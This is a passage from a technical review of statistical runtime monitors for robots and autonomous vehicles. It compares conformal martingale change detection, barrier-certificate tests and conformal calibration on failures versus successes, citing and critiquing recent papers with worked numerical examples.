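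$$P(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at some step } t) \le \alpha.$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the capital reaches $1/\alpha$. No stopping rule makes a fair game profitable, so the expected final capital is at most the starting capital of 1. If the capital reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability $P$, the expected final capital is at least $P/\alpha$, so $P$ is at most $\alpha$. A monitor that raises an alarm when the capital reaches $1/\alpha$ therefore has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of ever raising a false alarm.

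For example, with the bet $f(p) = 0.5/\sqrt{p}$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the alarm goes off when the evidence reaches 20. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the evidence by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. At the start, two p-values of 0.01 bring the evidence to 25 and set off the alarm. If five ordinary steps with p-values of 0.5 come first, the evidence shrinks to 0.18. Two p-values of 0.01 then raise it only to 4.4, and a third raises it to 22 and sets off the alarm.

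### Restarting the bet

The gambler's losses keep growing during normal operation. After 1,000 ordinary steps, the gambler in this example needs 218 p-values of 0.01 to reach the alarm level. In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) credit Eliades and Papadopoulos with describing this slow recovery in 2022. In one of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's own examples, the detection delay grows at least in proportion to the length of the normal stretch before the change. They trace the use of conformal ranks in sequential tests to work by Vovk and colleagues in 2003.

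The remedy is to start a new gambler at every step, so that one starts betting when the fault begins. If each starts with a capital of 1, their combined capital after $t$ normal steps averages $t$. A monitor that raises an alarm when the combined capital reaches $\gamma$ therefore takes at least $\gamma$ steps on average to raise a false alarm. This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. The cumulative-sum procedure, or CUSUM, uses only the largest individual capital. With the same threshold, it never raises an alarm before the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure does, so its average run length is also at least $\gamma$.

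Alternatively, the gamblers can share a single unit of starting capital, with later gamblers getting less. Ville's inequality then applies to their total capital, so raising an alarm when it reaches $1/\alpha$ again limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to $\alpha$. The table shows how many p-values of 0.01 in a row each method needs to raise an alarm after a run of p-values of 0.5. The figures for shared capital use a weighting that Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recommend and count only the richest gambler's capital.

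| Ordinary steps before the fault | One gambler, 5% chance of ever a false alarm | Restarts sharing one unit, same 5% | CUSUM, average run length at least 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 100 | 24 | 7 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 218 | 9 | 6 |

A monitor with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, because any chance of never raising one would make the average infinite. It therefore cannot also guarantee a limit below 1 on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. A long average run length doesn't rule out early false alarms either. A monitor that raises one at the first step in half of all runs, and after 20,000 steps in the rest, has an average run length of about 10,000. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that their restarted procedures avoid this problem, because the chance of a false alarm within the first $m$ steps is at most $m/\gamma$,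 or 1 per cent over the first 100 steps when $\gamma = 10{,}000$.

### How short the delay can be

A longer run length delays the alarm after a real fault, but only slightly, because the evidence from successive p-values is multiplied together. In the running example, a fivefold increase in the run length requires only one more p-value of 0.01 before the alarm.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay can be as short as about $\log\gamma / D$ steps, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how strongly the faulty scores differ from the normal ones. No detector with the same limits on false alarms can do better to first order as $\gamma$ grows, even if it knows both distributions. If normal scores follow a bell curve and the fault raises their mean by 1.2 standard deviations, $D$ is 0.72, so the delay is about 13 steps for a run length $\gamma$ of 10,000 and about 19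 steps for a million. If the detector must instead keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm at a fixed level, the delay is about $\log T / D$, where $T$ is the number of normal steps before the change.

Their method has to learn how to bet in order to approach these limits without knowing either distribution. It divides the stream into short blocks and uses a histogram of the p-values in one block to reorder the ranks in the next, so that the ranks that have become more common come last. It then spreads its capital over a fixed list of bets that favour high ranks, starting with a fresh mixture of these bets at each restart. Applying the older CUSUM to one continuing mixture doesn't have the same effect, because by the time of the change most of the capital is in whichever bet lost least during normal operation, and that may be the wrong bet for the fault.

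The simulations used a simpler version with one fixed bet, not the learned version to which the optimality theorem applies. They ran 50 streams for each change time. At the latest change time, restarting cut the median delay by a factor of roughly 350.

The theorem also requires a long normal stretch before the fault. Each score joins the set against which later scores are ranked, so new faulty scores look less unusual as earlier ones accumulate. Suppose a fault pushes every score above all the healthy ones. With the bet $0.5/\sqrt{p}$, the evidence stops growing, on average, once faulty steps outnumber healthy ones by about two to one. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove a general form of this limitation: if the change comes at a fixed early step, no distribution-free detector with a bounded chance of ever raising a false alarm is certain to detect every kind of change, even if it runs forever.

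### Correlated steps look like a fault

All these guarantees are about testing whether the scores are exchangeable, and the optimality result also assumes independent observations. The steps of a normal rollout are not exchangeable, so a conformal test martingale may correctly reject exchangeability and raise an alarm even though the robot is healthy.

Correlation does more harm when evidence accumulates than it did with a fixed per-step threshold, where it only bunched the alarms together. For example, a healthy stream with a long history might have a score that holds one value for 20 steps and then jumps to a new independent value. Each time the value falls in roughly the top tenth, the monitor gets 20 p-values of about 0.1 in a row. The bet $0.5/\sqrt{p}$ multiplies the evidence by about 1.6 at each step, which is enough to pass 10,000 by the end of the stretch. The CUSUM monitor therefore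 raises a false alarm about every 200 steps, although its nominal average run length is at least 10,000.

A monitor can instead bet once per rollout, using a p-value computed from the rollout's highest score. This tests the hypothesis that whole rollouts are exchangeable. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 per cent across all the robot's normal rollouts, whereas a whole-rollout threshold allows a 5 per cent chance in each one. Such a monitor suits gradual changes, such as a gripper wearing out over weeks, but it can't prevent a failure in the current rollout because the p-value is available only when the rollout ends.

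In 2020, before anyone had solved this problem, Feiyang Cai and Xenofon Koutsoukos applied test martingales to learned cyber-physical systems, using them to detect unfamiliar camera images in simulations of emergency braking and self-driving.

### One frozen calibration set

The p-values are independent only if every new score is added to the reference set. Engineers often prefer to rank all new scores against one fixed calibration set, which keeps faulty scores out of the reference set. Each p-value is still valid on its own, but Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that p-values from a shared calibration set depend on one another. If the set happens to contain unusually low scores, every later p-value is too small, and a gambler can profit from the same error at every step.

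A small example shows how far the false-alarm rate can rise. A monitor has nine calibration scores and bets on each new score, doubling its capital if the score is higher than all nine and multiplying it by 8/9 otherwise. Averaged over all calibration sets, a normal score is higher than all nine with probability 1/10, so the first bet is fair. For a particular set, however, this probability is fixed and can differ from 1/10. If it is above 14.5 per cent, the capital tends to grow on healthy data and an alarm is certain eventually. This happens for 24 per cent of calibration sets, so the chance of a false alarm is at least 24 per cent, well above the 5 per cent limit that Ville's inequality seemed to guarantee. With 99 calibration scores and the same bet on p-values of 0.1 or less, a false alarm is still certain for about 8 per cent of sets.

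Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, monitors classifiers that screen prompts sent to language models. He computes a p-value $p$ for each new score by ranking it against 500 frozen scores from harmless prompts. The monitor starts a new running product of the factors $0.3\,p^{-0.7}$ at every step, keeps the latest 50 products, and raises an alarm when any of them reaches $50/\alpha$. Leong acknowledges that Ville's inequality requires each p-value to be valid given the earlier ones, and that he does not prove this for a frozen set. Even if it were true, his bound would cover only the first 50 steps, because products started later add further chances of a false alarm.

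He therefore describes the alarm rate as an empirical result. For each of four classifiers, at most 1 per cent of 200 simulated normal streams raised an alarm. But he drew those streams from the same 500 scores that made up the reference set. The reference set therefore matched the normal data exactly, and the test could not reveal errors from a calibration set that happens to be unrepresentative.

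Leong suggests either calibrating the alarm level on the highest evidence reached over the intended running time or dividing the allowed false-alarm probability among the starting points. For a robot with separate rollouts, the first repair means treating the evidence as another anomaly score and calibrating its highest value on whole rollouts. The false-alarm bound then holds whether or not the bets are valid, but it again applies per rollout and does not rely on Ville's inequality. The second repair still needs valid bets.

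### Testing a safety certificate instead

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses betting, but without conformal p-values or the assumption of exchangeability. It tests a barrier certificate, a function $B$ of the system's state that serves as a proof of safety. $B$ is never negative, is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe region, and has an expected value that does not rise from one step to the next while the system is inside that region. By Ville's inequality, these properties imply that a system starting at $x_0$ leaves the safe region with probability at most $B(x_0)$.

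When a neural network learns $B$ from data, the first two conditions are easy to build in. The third may fail, either because training missed part of the state space or because the system has changed since. The monitor therefore tests the hypothesis

$$E\big[B(x_{t+1}) \mid \text{everything up to step } t\big] \le B(x_t).$$

Because the expectation is conditional on the whole past, the steps can depend on each other in any way. The hypothesis concerns only the expected drift of $B$, so the test needs no reference distribution and no calibration set for its threshold.

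At each step, the monitor multiplies the evidence by $1 + \lambda_t\,\delta_{t+1}$, where $\delta_{t+1} = B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t)$ is the change in the barrier value. The stake $\lambda_t$ is at least zero and is fixed before the change is known. If the hypothesis holds, the expected factor is at most 1. Since $B$ can't fall below zero, keeping $\lambda_t$ at or below $1/B(x_t)$ ensures that the evidence never becomes negative. If the monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches $1/\alpha$, Ville's inequality then limits the chance of a false alarm in an episode to $\alpha$.

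Always staking the maximum makes the evidence equal to $B(x_t)/B(x_0)$, which Cao and colleagues call direct monitoring. Direct monitoring loses evidence whenever $B$ falls. Suppose $B$ drops from 0.2 to 0.02 and then climbs to 0.4. Direct monitoring ends with evidence of 2. A gambler who staked nothing during the fall and the maximum during the climb would end with 20, enough for an alarm at $\alpha = 0.05$.

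Their adaptive rule is meant to do this without knowing future values of $B$. It keeps a running sum $S_t$ of recent changes in $B$ and a running sum $Q_t$ of their squares, multiplying both sums by 0.92 at each step before adding the new value. The stake is $S_t/Q_t$, capped at the smaller of 100 and $1/B(x_t)$, and it is zero while $S_t$ is negative. A poor stake can delay detection, but the false-alarm bound still holds.

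The bound covers one episode, after which the evidence resets to 1. To limit the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent over 100 episodes, an engineer can limit it to 0.05 per cent in each episode, which raises the alarm level from 20 to 2,000. The evidence takes longer to reach the higher level, but the monitor needs no extra calibration data. A conformal threshold for whole rollouts would need at least 1,999 calibration rollouts to guarantee the same limit per episode.

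### A boundary that changes over the episode

Cao and colleagues also let the alarm level vary over an episode of at most $K$ steps. At step $t$ it is

$$\frac{a^{K-t}}{\alpha}.$$

With $a = 1$ the boundary is constant. With $a > 1$, called patient, it starts high and falls to $1/\alpha$ at the end. The default for $K = 400$ and $\alpha = 0.05$ starts near 1,090 and falls to 20. The chance of a false alarm by step $t$ is then at most $\alpha\,a^{-(K-t)}$, which is very small early on. This helps if harmless disturbances are common at the start, such as a drone wobbling after take-off. But the patient boundary is never below the constant one, so it can only delay or remove alarms.

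With $a < 1$, the level starts below $1/\alpha$ and rises towards it. Alarms come sooner, but the bound on false alarms over the episode grows to $\alpha\,a^{-(K-1)}$. The impatient setting in their experiments raises this bound from 5 to 13.6 per cent. Cao and colleagues show that a looser bound is unavoidable, since any fixed boundary that falls below $1/\alpha$ violates the $\alpha$ bound for some valid evidence process.

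### Valid and invalid certificates in simulation

They first tested the monitor on small simulated systems, with 1,000 starting states, 1,000 runs from each, 400 steps per run and $\alpha = 0.05$. For the two systems with provably valid certificates, the adaptive rule with the constant boundary had an alarm rate of at most 0.9 per cent from any starting state, compared with 4.8 per cent for direct monitoring, both below the 5 per cent bound.

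Two other systems had invalid certificates. In the first, an outside push began at step 100 and made a previously valid certificate invalid. In the second, the certificate, learned by a neural network, was faulty from the start. The adaptive rule's alarm rate exceeded 5 per cent from 82 per cent of starting states in the first system and 79 per cent in the second, compared with 18 and 24 per cent for direct monitoring. Direct monitoring did better from some starting states in the first system, raising an alarm in every run from those states.

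An alarm can be correct without predicting failure. In the pushed system, 47 per cent of runs set off the alarm with the patient boundary. These alarms were correct because the certificate no longer described the system, but none of the runs left the safe region. In the system with the learned certificate, 43 per cent of runs left the safe region. Stopping at the alarm reduced this to 23 per cent, so more than half of the departures still happened.

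### A vision-language-action policy

The most demanding test used $\pi_{0.5}$, a pre-trained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It had three simulated tasks: opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack. Cao and colleagues defined leaving a box-shaped workspace as unsafe, and trained one barrier per task on 20 fault-free rollouts and 120 constructed unsafe states. They introduced six faults, which rotated the robot's commands by various angles or pushed its hand with a constant force. They ran each task with each fault from ten starting states, which gave 180 faulty rollouts of up to 300 steps.

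Without intervention, 83 of the 180 left the workspace. The table shows the results when an alarm stopped the arm, with $\alpha = 0.1$.

| Boundary | Bound on false alarms per rollout, if the certificate is valid | Faulty rollouts with an alarm | Left the workspace despite the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 27% | 137 | 19 |
| Constant | 10% | 131 | 40 |
| Patient | 10% | 63 | 65 |

Cao and colleagues used the impatient boundary for their main result, so the 10 per cent level does not apply to it. In one success, the monitor raised an alarm at step 154 of a rollout in which the arm would otherwise have left the workspace at step 206. In most of the failures the monitor missed, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated.

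Here too, alarms did not always coincide with failures. None of the 30 rollouts with a 10-newton push left the workspace, but 15 triggered an alarm. Stopping the arm reduced the number of completed tasks under that fault from 12 to 10.

No alarm occurred in 30 fault-free rollouts, which is encouraging but compatible with a true alarm rate of up to about 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The theorem offers less support than the table suggests, because it counts an alarm as false only if the certificate is valid when the alarm is raised. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their training method does not guarantee a valid certificate. If a learned barrier tends to rise during part of a fault-free rollout, the monitor may raise alarms there at any rate without contradicting the theorem. A conformal threshold directly limits the alarm rate on fault-free rollouts.

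The barrier also took 134 physical quantities from the simulator as input, including the exact positions of the objects, which a real robot would have to estimate from its sensors. Cao and colleagues did not compare the barrier with a conformally calibrated monitor. They left a CUSUM detector calibrated on successful rollouts out of their main comparison, arguing that their own method needs no calibration set, although each barrier took 20 fault-free rollouts to train.

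## Whether to guarantee few false alarms or few missed failures

A limit on false alarms does not ensure that a monitor detects failures, because a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies any such limit. For example, the bound that Agia and colleagues prove for STAC limits alarms on successful rollouts but does not limit missed failures. The monitor of Römer and colleagues missed 41 per cent of failures when it used a constant threshold calibrated on successful rollouts. Some researchers therefore calibrate on failures and guarantee a low miss rate instead.

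Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, choose to guarantee few missed failures because failing to warn a driver can end in a collision, while an unnecessary warning may only be an inconvenience. They then aim for as few false alarms as the score allows.

### A threshold from the lowest failure scores

The recipe mirrors split conformal prediction. Collect $M$ failures and compute the anomaly score of each. To miss at most a share $\varepsilon$ of future failures, set the threshold at the $k$-th lowest of these scores, with $k = \lfloor \varepsilon(M+1) \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down. Raise an alarm on any score at or above the threshold. The monitor misses a new failure only if its score ranks among the $k$ lowest of all $M+1$. If the new failure is exchangeable with the recorded ones, the rank argument gives

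$$P(\text{miss}) \le \frac{k}{M+1} \le \varepsilon.$$

With 30 failures and a 5 per cent target, $k = 1$, so the threshold is the lowest of the 30 scores. A new failure scores below all of them with probability $1/31$, about 3.2 per cent. The smallest usable set again has $1/\varepsilon - 1$ examples, which is 19 here. With fewer than 19 failures, the monitor has to raise an alarm every time to meet the target.

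Luo and colleagues write the bound as $\varepsilon + 1/(M+1)$ because their rule rounds the other way. Lowering $\varepsilon$ by $1/(M+1)$ beforehand makes the bound equal the target.

The bound on missed failures doesn't depend on safe examples, so engineers can seek out failures even if this makes them far more common in the calibration data than in deployment. When Luo and colleagues deleted safe examples to raise the proportion of unsafe ones, the error rates hardly changed.

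When there are few failures to calibrate on, guaranteeing a low miss rate causes many false alarms, however good the score is. Luo and colleagues prove that with $M$ failures, any rule that uses only the ranking of the scores and guarantees a miss rate of $\varepsilon$ has a false-alarm rate of at least $1-(M+1)\varepsilon$. With nine failures and a guaranteed miss rate of 5 per cent, at least half of all safe situations set off the alarm.

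They also compare their data requirement with that of a guarantee that holds with stated confidence for one fixed threshold, which they say needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ failures. That estimate is too high. If the scores are independent and the threshold is the lowest of $M$ failure scores, the true miss rate exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^M$. Fifty-nine failures are therefore enough for 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is at most 5 per cent, while their formula gives about 600. The stronger guarantee needs about three times the minimum of 19 failures, not thirty times.

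### Driver warnings and robot grasps

Luo and colleagues first tested the method on a driver-warning system. An existing model predicted where other road users would go, and the system warned the driver if the predicted distance to any of them was too small. A situation counted as unsafe if the true distance later fell below a set limit. The data came from 952 20-second scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore, with one random trajectory taken from each to avoid correlated examples. With 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration, the average miss rate over 100 random splits stayed within the bound, and the false-alarm rate was well below 1 per cent.

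That false-alarm rate is per trajectory, so it is hard to tell from it how often a driver would get a false warning. At 0.5 per cent, a driver who meets one other road user every 20 seconds would get about one an hour, and more in heavy traffic.

In the second test, on grasping, a neural network estimated the probability that a robot would successfully pick up and carry a synthetic object, and the system warned if this probability was too low. With a target miss rate of 5 per cent, the system missed 5 per cent of failures and raised false alarms on 11 per cent of good grasps. With a 10 per cent target, it missed 10 per cent of failures and raised false alarms on 4 per cent of good grasps. Luo and colleagues then replaced the network's estimate with random numbers. The miss rate still met the target, but between 90 and 95 per cent of good grasps set off the alarm.

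In both tests the system made one decision per example, whereas a runtime monitor makes one at every step.

### One score from each failing rollout

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) extends the same calibration to a monitor that checks repeatedly. The controller relies on a neural network that estimates the vehicle's state from camera images. A perception fault occurs when the estimate's error exceeds a fixed tolerance. The controller is provably safe as long as the error stays within this tolerance, so the monitor must raise an alarm no later than the first fault.

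From each calibration rollout that contains a fault, they keep only the score at the moment of the first fault and discard the rest. Rollouts are independent, so these scores are too, and the rank argument applies. One score is enough because a monitor misses the fault only if it stays silent at every step up to and including the faulty one. That cannot be more likely than staying silent at the faulty step alone:

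$$P(\text{silent at every step up to the fault}) \le P(\text{silent at the fault}).$$

This holds however the steps depend on each other, so nobody has to analyse a long series of correlated tests.

Checking more often during a rollout can only reduce misses, so a threshold calibrated on failures can rely on one well-chosen moment. But the extra checks can only add false alarms, so a threshold calibrated on successes has to account for the whole rollout.

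The shortcut makes the monitor more cautious than necessary. If a failing rollout has scores of 2, 6 and 4, with the fault at the third step, it contributes 4, the score at the fault, to the calibration set, although a monitor with a threshold of 5 would have raised an alarm a step earlier. Calibrating on the highest score up to the fault would give the same guarantee. The threshold would be at least as high, so the monitor would raise no more false alarms and possibly fewer.

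Sinha and colleagues state their bound as

$$P(\text{miss}) \le \delta + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|+1} + d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P, P').$$

Here $\delta$ is the miss rate the user will tolerate. The fraction is the same rounding term as in Luo and colleagues' bound, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ counts only the calibration rollouts that contain a fault. If ten of a hundred rollouts contain a fault, the rounding term is $1/11$, about 9 percentage points.

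The last term is the total variation distance between two distributions of the true state, the estimate and the score at the first fault. $P$ describes the calibration rollouts, and $P'$ describes deployed rollouts with no alarm before the fault. The distance grows, for example, if the weather changes or if a different controller collected the calibration data and its faults occurred elsewhere. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that bounding the distance tightly requires further assumptions.

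They claim that the distance is zero under two conditions. The calibration and deployment environments must come from the same distribution, and the deployed controller must collect the calibration data under a supervisor that knows the true error and triggers the fallback exactly when a fault occurs. But they overlook that $P'$ describes only deployed rollouts in which the monitor was silent before the fault. If the score stays constant throughout each rollout, the monitor is also silent at the fault, so these rollouts all have low scores. The calibration rollouts include high scores too, so the distance is large even though the controller and the distribution of environments have not changed.

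The guarantee still holds because the proof does not need the condition that no alarm came earlier. It can instead cover all rollouts that would reach a fault if no alarm interrupted them. Under the two conditions, their scores at the fault are exchangeable with the calibration scores, so the inequality above limits their miss rate to $\delta + 1/(|\mathcal{A}|+1)$.

### A taxiing aircraft

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on an aircraft taxiing along a runway in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. The perception network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings. Every rollout began in clear conditions, and in about a third of them, rain, snow, darkness or another disturbance set in after 13 to 19 seconds. A fault was an error of more than 7 degrees in heading or 1.3 metres in distance from the centre line. For the anomaly score, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses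 and rebuilds images but rebuilds unfamiliar ones poorly. An alarm made the aircraft brake to a stop.

The monitor was calibrated on 100 rollouts and tested on 900. The miss rate stayed below its bound at every setting, and the false-alarm rate was close to zero for bounds as low as 5 per cent. With a bound of 10 per cent, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80 per cent of the aircraft that stopped would otherwise have left it.

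These are good results from probably no more than about 33 faults, since only a third of the rollouts had poor visibility. But the conditions were favourable. An autoencoder trained on clear mornings is almost certain to reconstruct rain and snow badly, so the scores separated well. The test disturbances also came from the same list as the calibration ones.

A false alarm is disruptive in this design because the system cannot return to normal operation afterward. The guarantee also requires a safe fallback at every moment, which restricts the vehicle's movement even when nothing is wrong. In a separate drone simulation, the controller planned a landing only after the fault occurred, and the drone came down in a forbidden zone representing a busy road.

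### Failures from human judgement and from simulation

Safety can be hard to define in a formula. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches rollouts and stops any that become unsafe. The monitor stores the state where each one stopped. It later raises an alarm when the current state's distance to a stored unsafe state is small relative to its distance to the nearest safe state.

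The method sets the threshold using the same stored failures. It scores each unsafe state against the others, as if that state were new. Reusing data like this usually invalidates the guarantee or requires a lot of computation, but the paper proves that it avoids both problems for nearest-neighbour scores. No failures have to be set aside, which helps when there are only 25. The bound on misses per rollout then follows from the same inequality that Sinha and colleagues use, without the extra condition on earlier alarms.

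One test used a simulated quadcopter that flew towards a goal with no information about four pillars in its way, and crashed in 52 per cent of flights. When the warning system used 25 recorded crashes and a tolerated miss rate of 20 per cent, the quadcopter had no collisions in 50 test flights. In another test, a quadcopter steered by camera images had to pass through a gate. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45. The average miss rate over 20 random splits, each with 30 unsafe flights for calibration, stayed below the target for all four ways of summarising the images, but the false-alarm rate depended strongly on which one was used.

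The guarantee counts an alarm at the final, unsafe state as a success, so the warning may come too late unless the person stops the rollout early. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) builds in warning time by calibrating on the observation made 0.25 seconds before each failure. Test pilots need time to abort abrupt manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour is only partly known. A linear model predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead, and the monitor compares this prediction with predictions from safe and unsafe flights.

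The researchers simulated a manoeuvre in which the pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. A flight was unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. They built the monitor from ten different training sets, each with 50 unsafe rollouts, and tested it on 500 trajectories. The average miss rate stayed below the target, even though an alarm less than 0.25 seconds before failure counted as a miss. The monitor also raised fewer false alarms than every alternative except one, which applied the known acceleration limit directly to the predicted state.

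The aircraft parameters for the calibration and test flights came from the same distribution, so the low miss rate mainly confirms the theorem and is weak evidence about a real aircraft whose behaviour may lie outside the simulated range. A quarter of a second is roughly how long a person takes to react to a signal, which leaves a pilot almost no time to act.

A warning prevents a failure only if the response works. In the human-feedback study, Feldman and colleagues also let the quadcopter switch to a backup controller when its planned path triggered an alarm. With a tolerated miss rate of 10 per cent, collisions fell from 52 to 14 per cent of flights. If the backup had prevented every collision the monitor warned of, and caused none of its own, the expected rate would have been at most 5.2 per cent.

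### The case for calibrating on successes

Researchers who calibrate on successes object that failures take many rollouts to collect. A policy that fails in 2 per cent of rollouts needs about 950 rollouts to produce 19 failures, but only about 20 to produce 19 successes.

The objection is weaker if the aim is to limit the share of all rollouts that end in failure without warning, rather than the share of failures that the monitor misses. If a policy fails with probability $\beta$ and the monitor misses a share $\varepsilon$ of failures, a share $\varepsilon\beta$ of rollouts end in an unwarned failure. To keep this share to at most $\eta$, Feldman and colleagues recommend choosing $\varepsilon = \eta/\beta$. For example, if a policy fails in 5 per cent of rollouts, a miss rate of 20 per cent is enough to keep unwarned failures to at most 1 per cent of rollouts. Calibrating the monitor to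 that miss rate takes at least four failures, which take about 80 rollouts to collect. In general, collecting the minimum number of failures takes about $1/\eta - 1/\beta$ rollouts, which never exceeds $1/\eta$, however rare failures are. Choosing $\varepsilon$ this way requires a reasonable estimate of $\beta$, and four failures are unlikely to represent everything that can go wrong.

The variety of failures is therefore the more serious difficulty, because a guarantee on misses covers only failures that resemble the calibration set.

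Feldman and colleagues tested this by changing where the quadcopter started, which determined which pillars it tended to hit. When all calibration flights started in one half of the room, the calibration data lacked the kind of failure that occurred from the other half, and the miss rate rose far above its 5 per cent target as more test flights started there. When a quarter or half of the calibration flights started in the other half, the data included both kinds of failure, and the miss rate stayed near 5 per cent whatever the mix at test time.

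The advantage of calibrating a monitor on successes is that its false-alarm bound still holds when a new kind of failure appears, because the bound concerns only normal rollouts. The monitor may miss the new failure, since this calibration doesn't guarantee a detection rate for any kind of failure.

The remaining objection is that a low miss rate helps little if false alarms are so frequent that operators switch the monitor off or approve every alarm without looking. Miss-rate calibration can produce a monitor with that many false alarms without any warning to the engineer, as the grasping test with random numbers showed.

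### When the scores overlap

How much the choice matters depends on how well the score separates normal rollouts from failing ones. The table assumes that the highest score in each rollout follows a bell curve, with the same spread for both groups but a higher mean for failing rollouts, whose scores are counted only up to the failure. It also assumes enough data to place the thresholds exactly. Because the two curves have the same shape, the miss rate when false alarms are held at 5 per cent equals the false-alarm rate when misses are held at 5 per cent.

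| Distance between the means, in standard deviations | Other error rate when one is held at 5% | Rollouts in an undecided zone between two thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 69% |
| 2 | 36% | 31% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 0.9% | none needed |

When the mean scores for normal operation and failures are two standard deviations apart, a threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the normal-operation mean keeps false alarms at 5 per cent but misses 36 per cent of failures. Lowering the threshold to 0.36 standard deviations above that mean cuts missed failures to 5 per cent but raises false alarms to 36 per cent. No single threshold can keep both rates at or below 5 per cent unless the means are at least 3.3 standard deviations apart. More calibration data cannot help, because it does not reduce the overlap between the two score distributions.

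An engineer can also use both thresholds. The monitor then raises a full alarm above 1.64, stays silent below 0.36 and reports an uncertain result in between. Of the normal rollouts, 64 per cent produce no alarm, 31 per cent an uncertain result and 5 per cent a full alarm. Of the failing rollouts, 64 per cent produce a full alarm, 31 per cent an uncertain result and 5 per cent no alarm.

Both guarantees also hold for finite samples if the upper threshold is set from the highest scores of successful rollouts and the lower threshold from failing rollouts. Targets of 5 per cent require at least 19 rollouts of each kind.

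The undecided zone is useful only if the robot has a less disruptive response than a full stop, such as slowing down, taking another camera image, or passing the case to a slower and more accurate check. If it stops in every undecided case, 36 per cent of normal rollouts end in a stop, as with the lower threshold alone. If it ignores those cases, it misses 36 per cent of failures, as with the upper threshold alone. An engineer can also tell from a large undecided zone that the score needs improving, which neither guarantee reveals by itself.

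### What a stop costs and what a failure costs

The grasping results of Luo and colleagues show how the better choice depends on how bad each kind of error is and how often failures occur. The table applies their two settings to 1,000 grasps.

| Grasps that would fail | Target miss rate | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 108 | 1 |
| 2% | 10% | 39 | 2 |
| 50% | 5% | 55 | 25 |
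| 50% | 10% | 20 | 50 |

This comparison assumes that every alarm causes one stop and that a stop prevents the failure. When 2 per cent of grasps fail, the stricter setting adds about 70 stops for each extra failure it catches, so it is worthwhile only if a failure is more than about 70 times as bad as a stop. When half of all grasps fail, it adds only 2.4 stops per extra failure caught. Neither $\alpha$ nor $\varepsilon$ depends on how often grasps fail, because each describes only one group of rollouts.

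A guarantee on the miss rate suits flight testing. Aborting a manoeuvre only means repeating the flight, whereas a failure can destroy the aircraft, and a realistic simulator can supply as many failures as the engineer wants. For a robot that sorts blocks, a false-alarm guarantee is more useful, because a failure may only mean another attempt and frequent interruptions could easily be worse than the failures they prevent. A false-alarm guarantee is also more credible when a robot takes on new tasks every week, because nobody has the representative sample of failures that a miss-rate guarantee needs.

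Researchers could test the objection about variety more widely by calibrating on all known kinds of failure except one and measuring how often the monitor misses that kind. If the miss rate stayed near its target across many tasks, the case for calibrating on failures would be much stronger. The quadcopter result is some evidence against calibrating on failures, but it comes from one simulated room and two groups of pillars.

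## How far one calibration set can be trusted

With 50 successful rollouts and a 10 per cent target, the false-alarm rate of 9.8 per cent is an average over calibration sets, but an engineer has only one set. Bates and colleagues point out that a guarantee that holds on average across researchers may not satisfy a particular researcher, who has one data set and will rely on it for years. The problem is more serious the more the true false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets.

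### The spread behind the average

In this example the threshold is the fifth-highest calibration score, and the true false-alarm rate is the share of all normal rollouts that score above it. This share exceeds a value $x$ exactly when at most four of the 50 calibration rollouts belong to the highest-scoring fraction $x$ of normal rollouts. If the rollouts are independent and no scores tie, each one belongs to that fraction with probability $x$, so

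$$P(\text{true rate} > x) = \sum_{j=0}^{4} \binom{50}{j} x^j (1-x)^{50-j}.$$

Across calibration sets, the true rate of false alarms follows a Beta(5, 46) distribution, with a mean of $5/51$, or 9.8 per cent, and a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points. On average, 43 calibration sets in 100 give a true rate above 10 per cent, 11 give one above 15 per cent, and about 2 give one above 20 per cent. Nine sets in ten give a rate between 4 and 17.4 per cent. These figures assume that the rollouts are independent, although the mean requires only that they be exchangeable.

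Running the robot for longer does not average out the error from an unlucky calibration set, because every later rollout is compared with the same threshold. Over 1,000 normal rollouts, the expected number of false alarms is 98. If each rollout had its own independent 9.8 per cent chance of a false alarm, the standard deviation of the count would be about 9. With a shared threshold, it is 42. Bates and colleagues prove that the correlation between any two later rollouts is $1/(N+2)$, which is $1/52$ here. This correlation is negligible for two rollouts but accounts for most of the variation in the count over 1,000.

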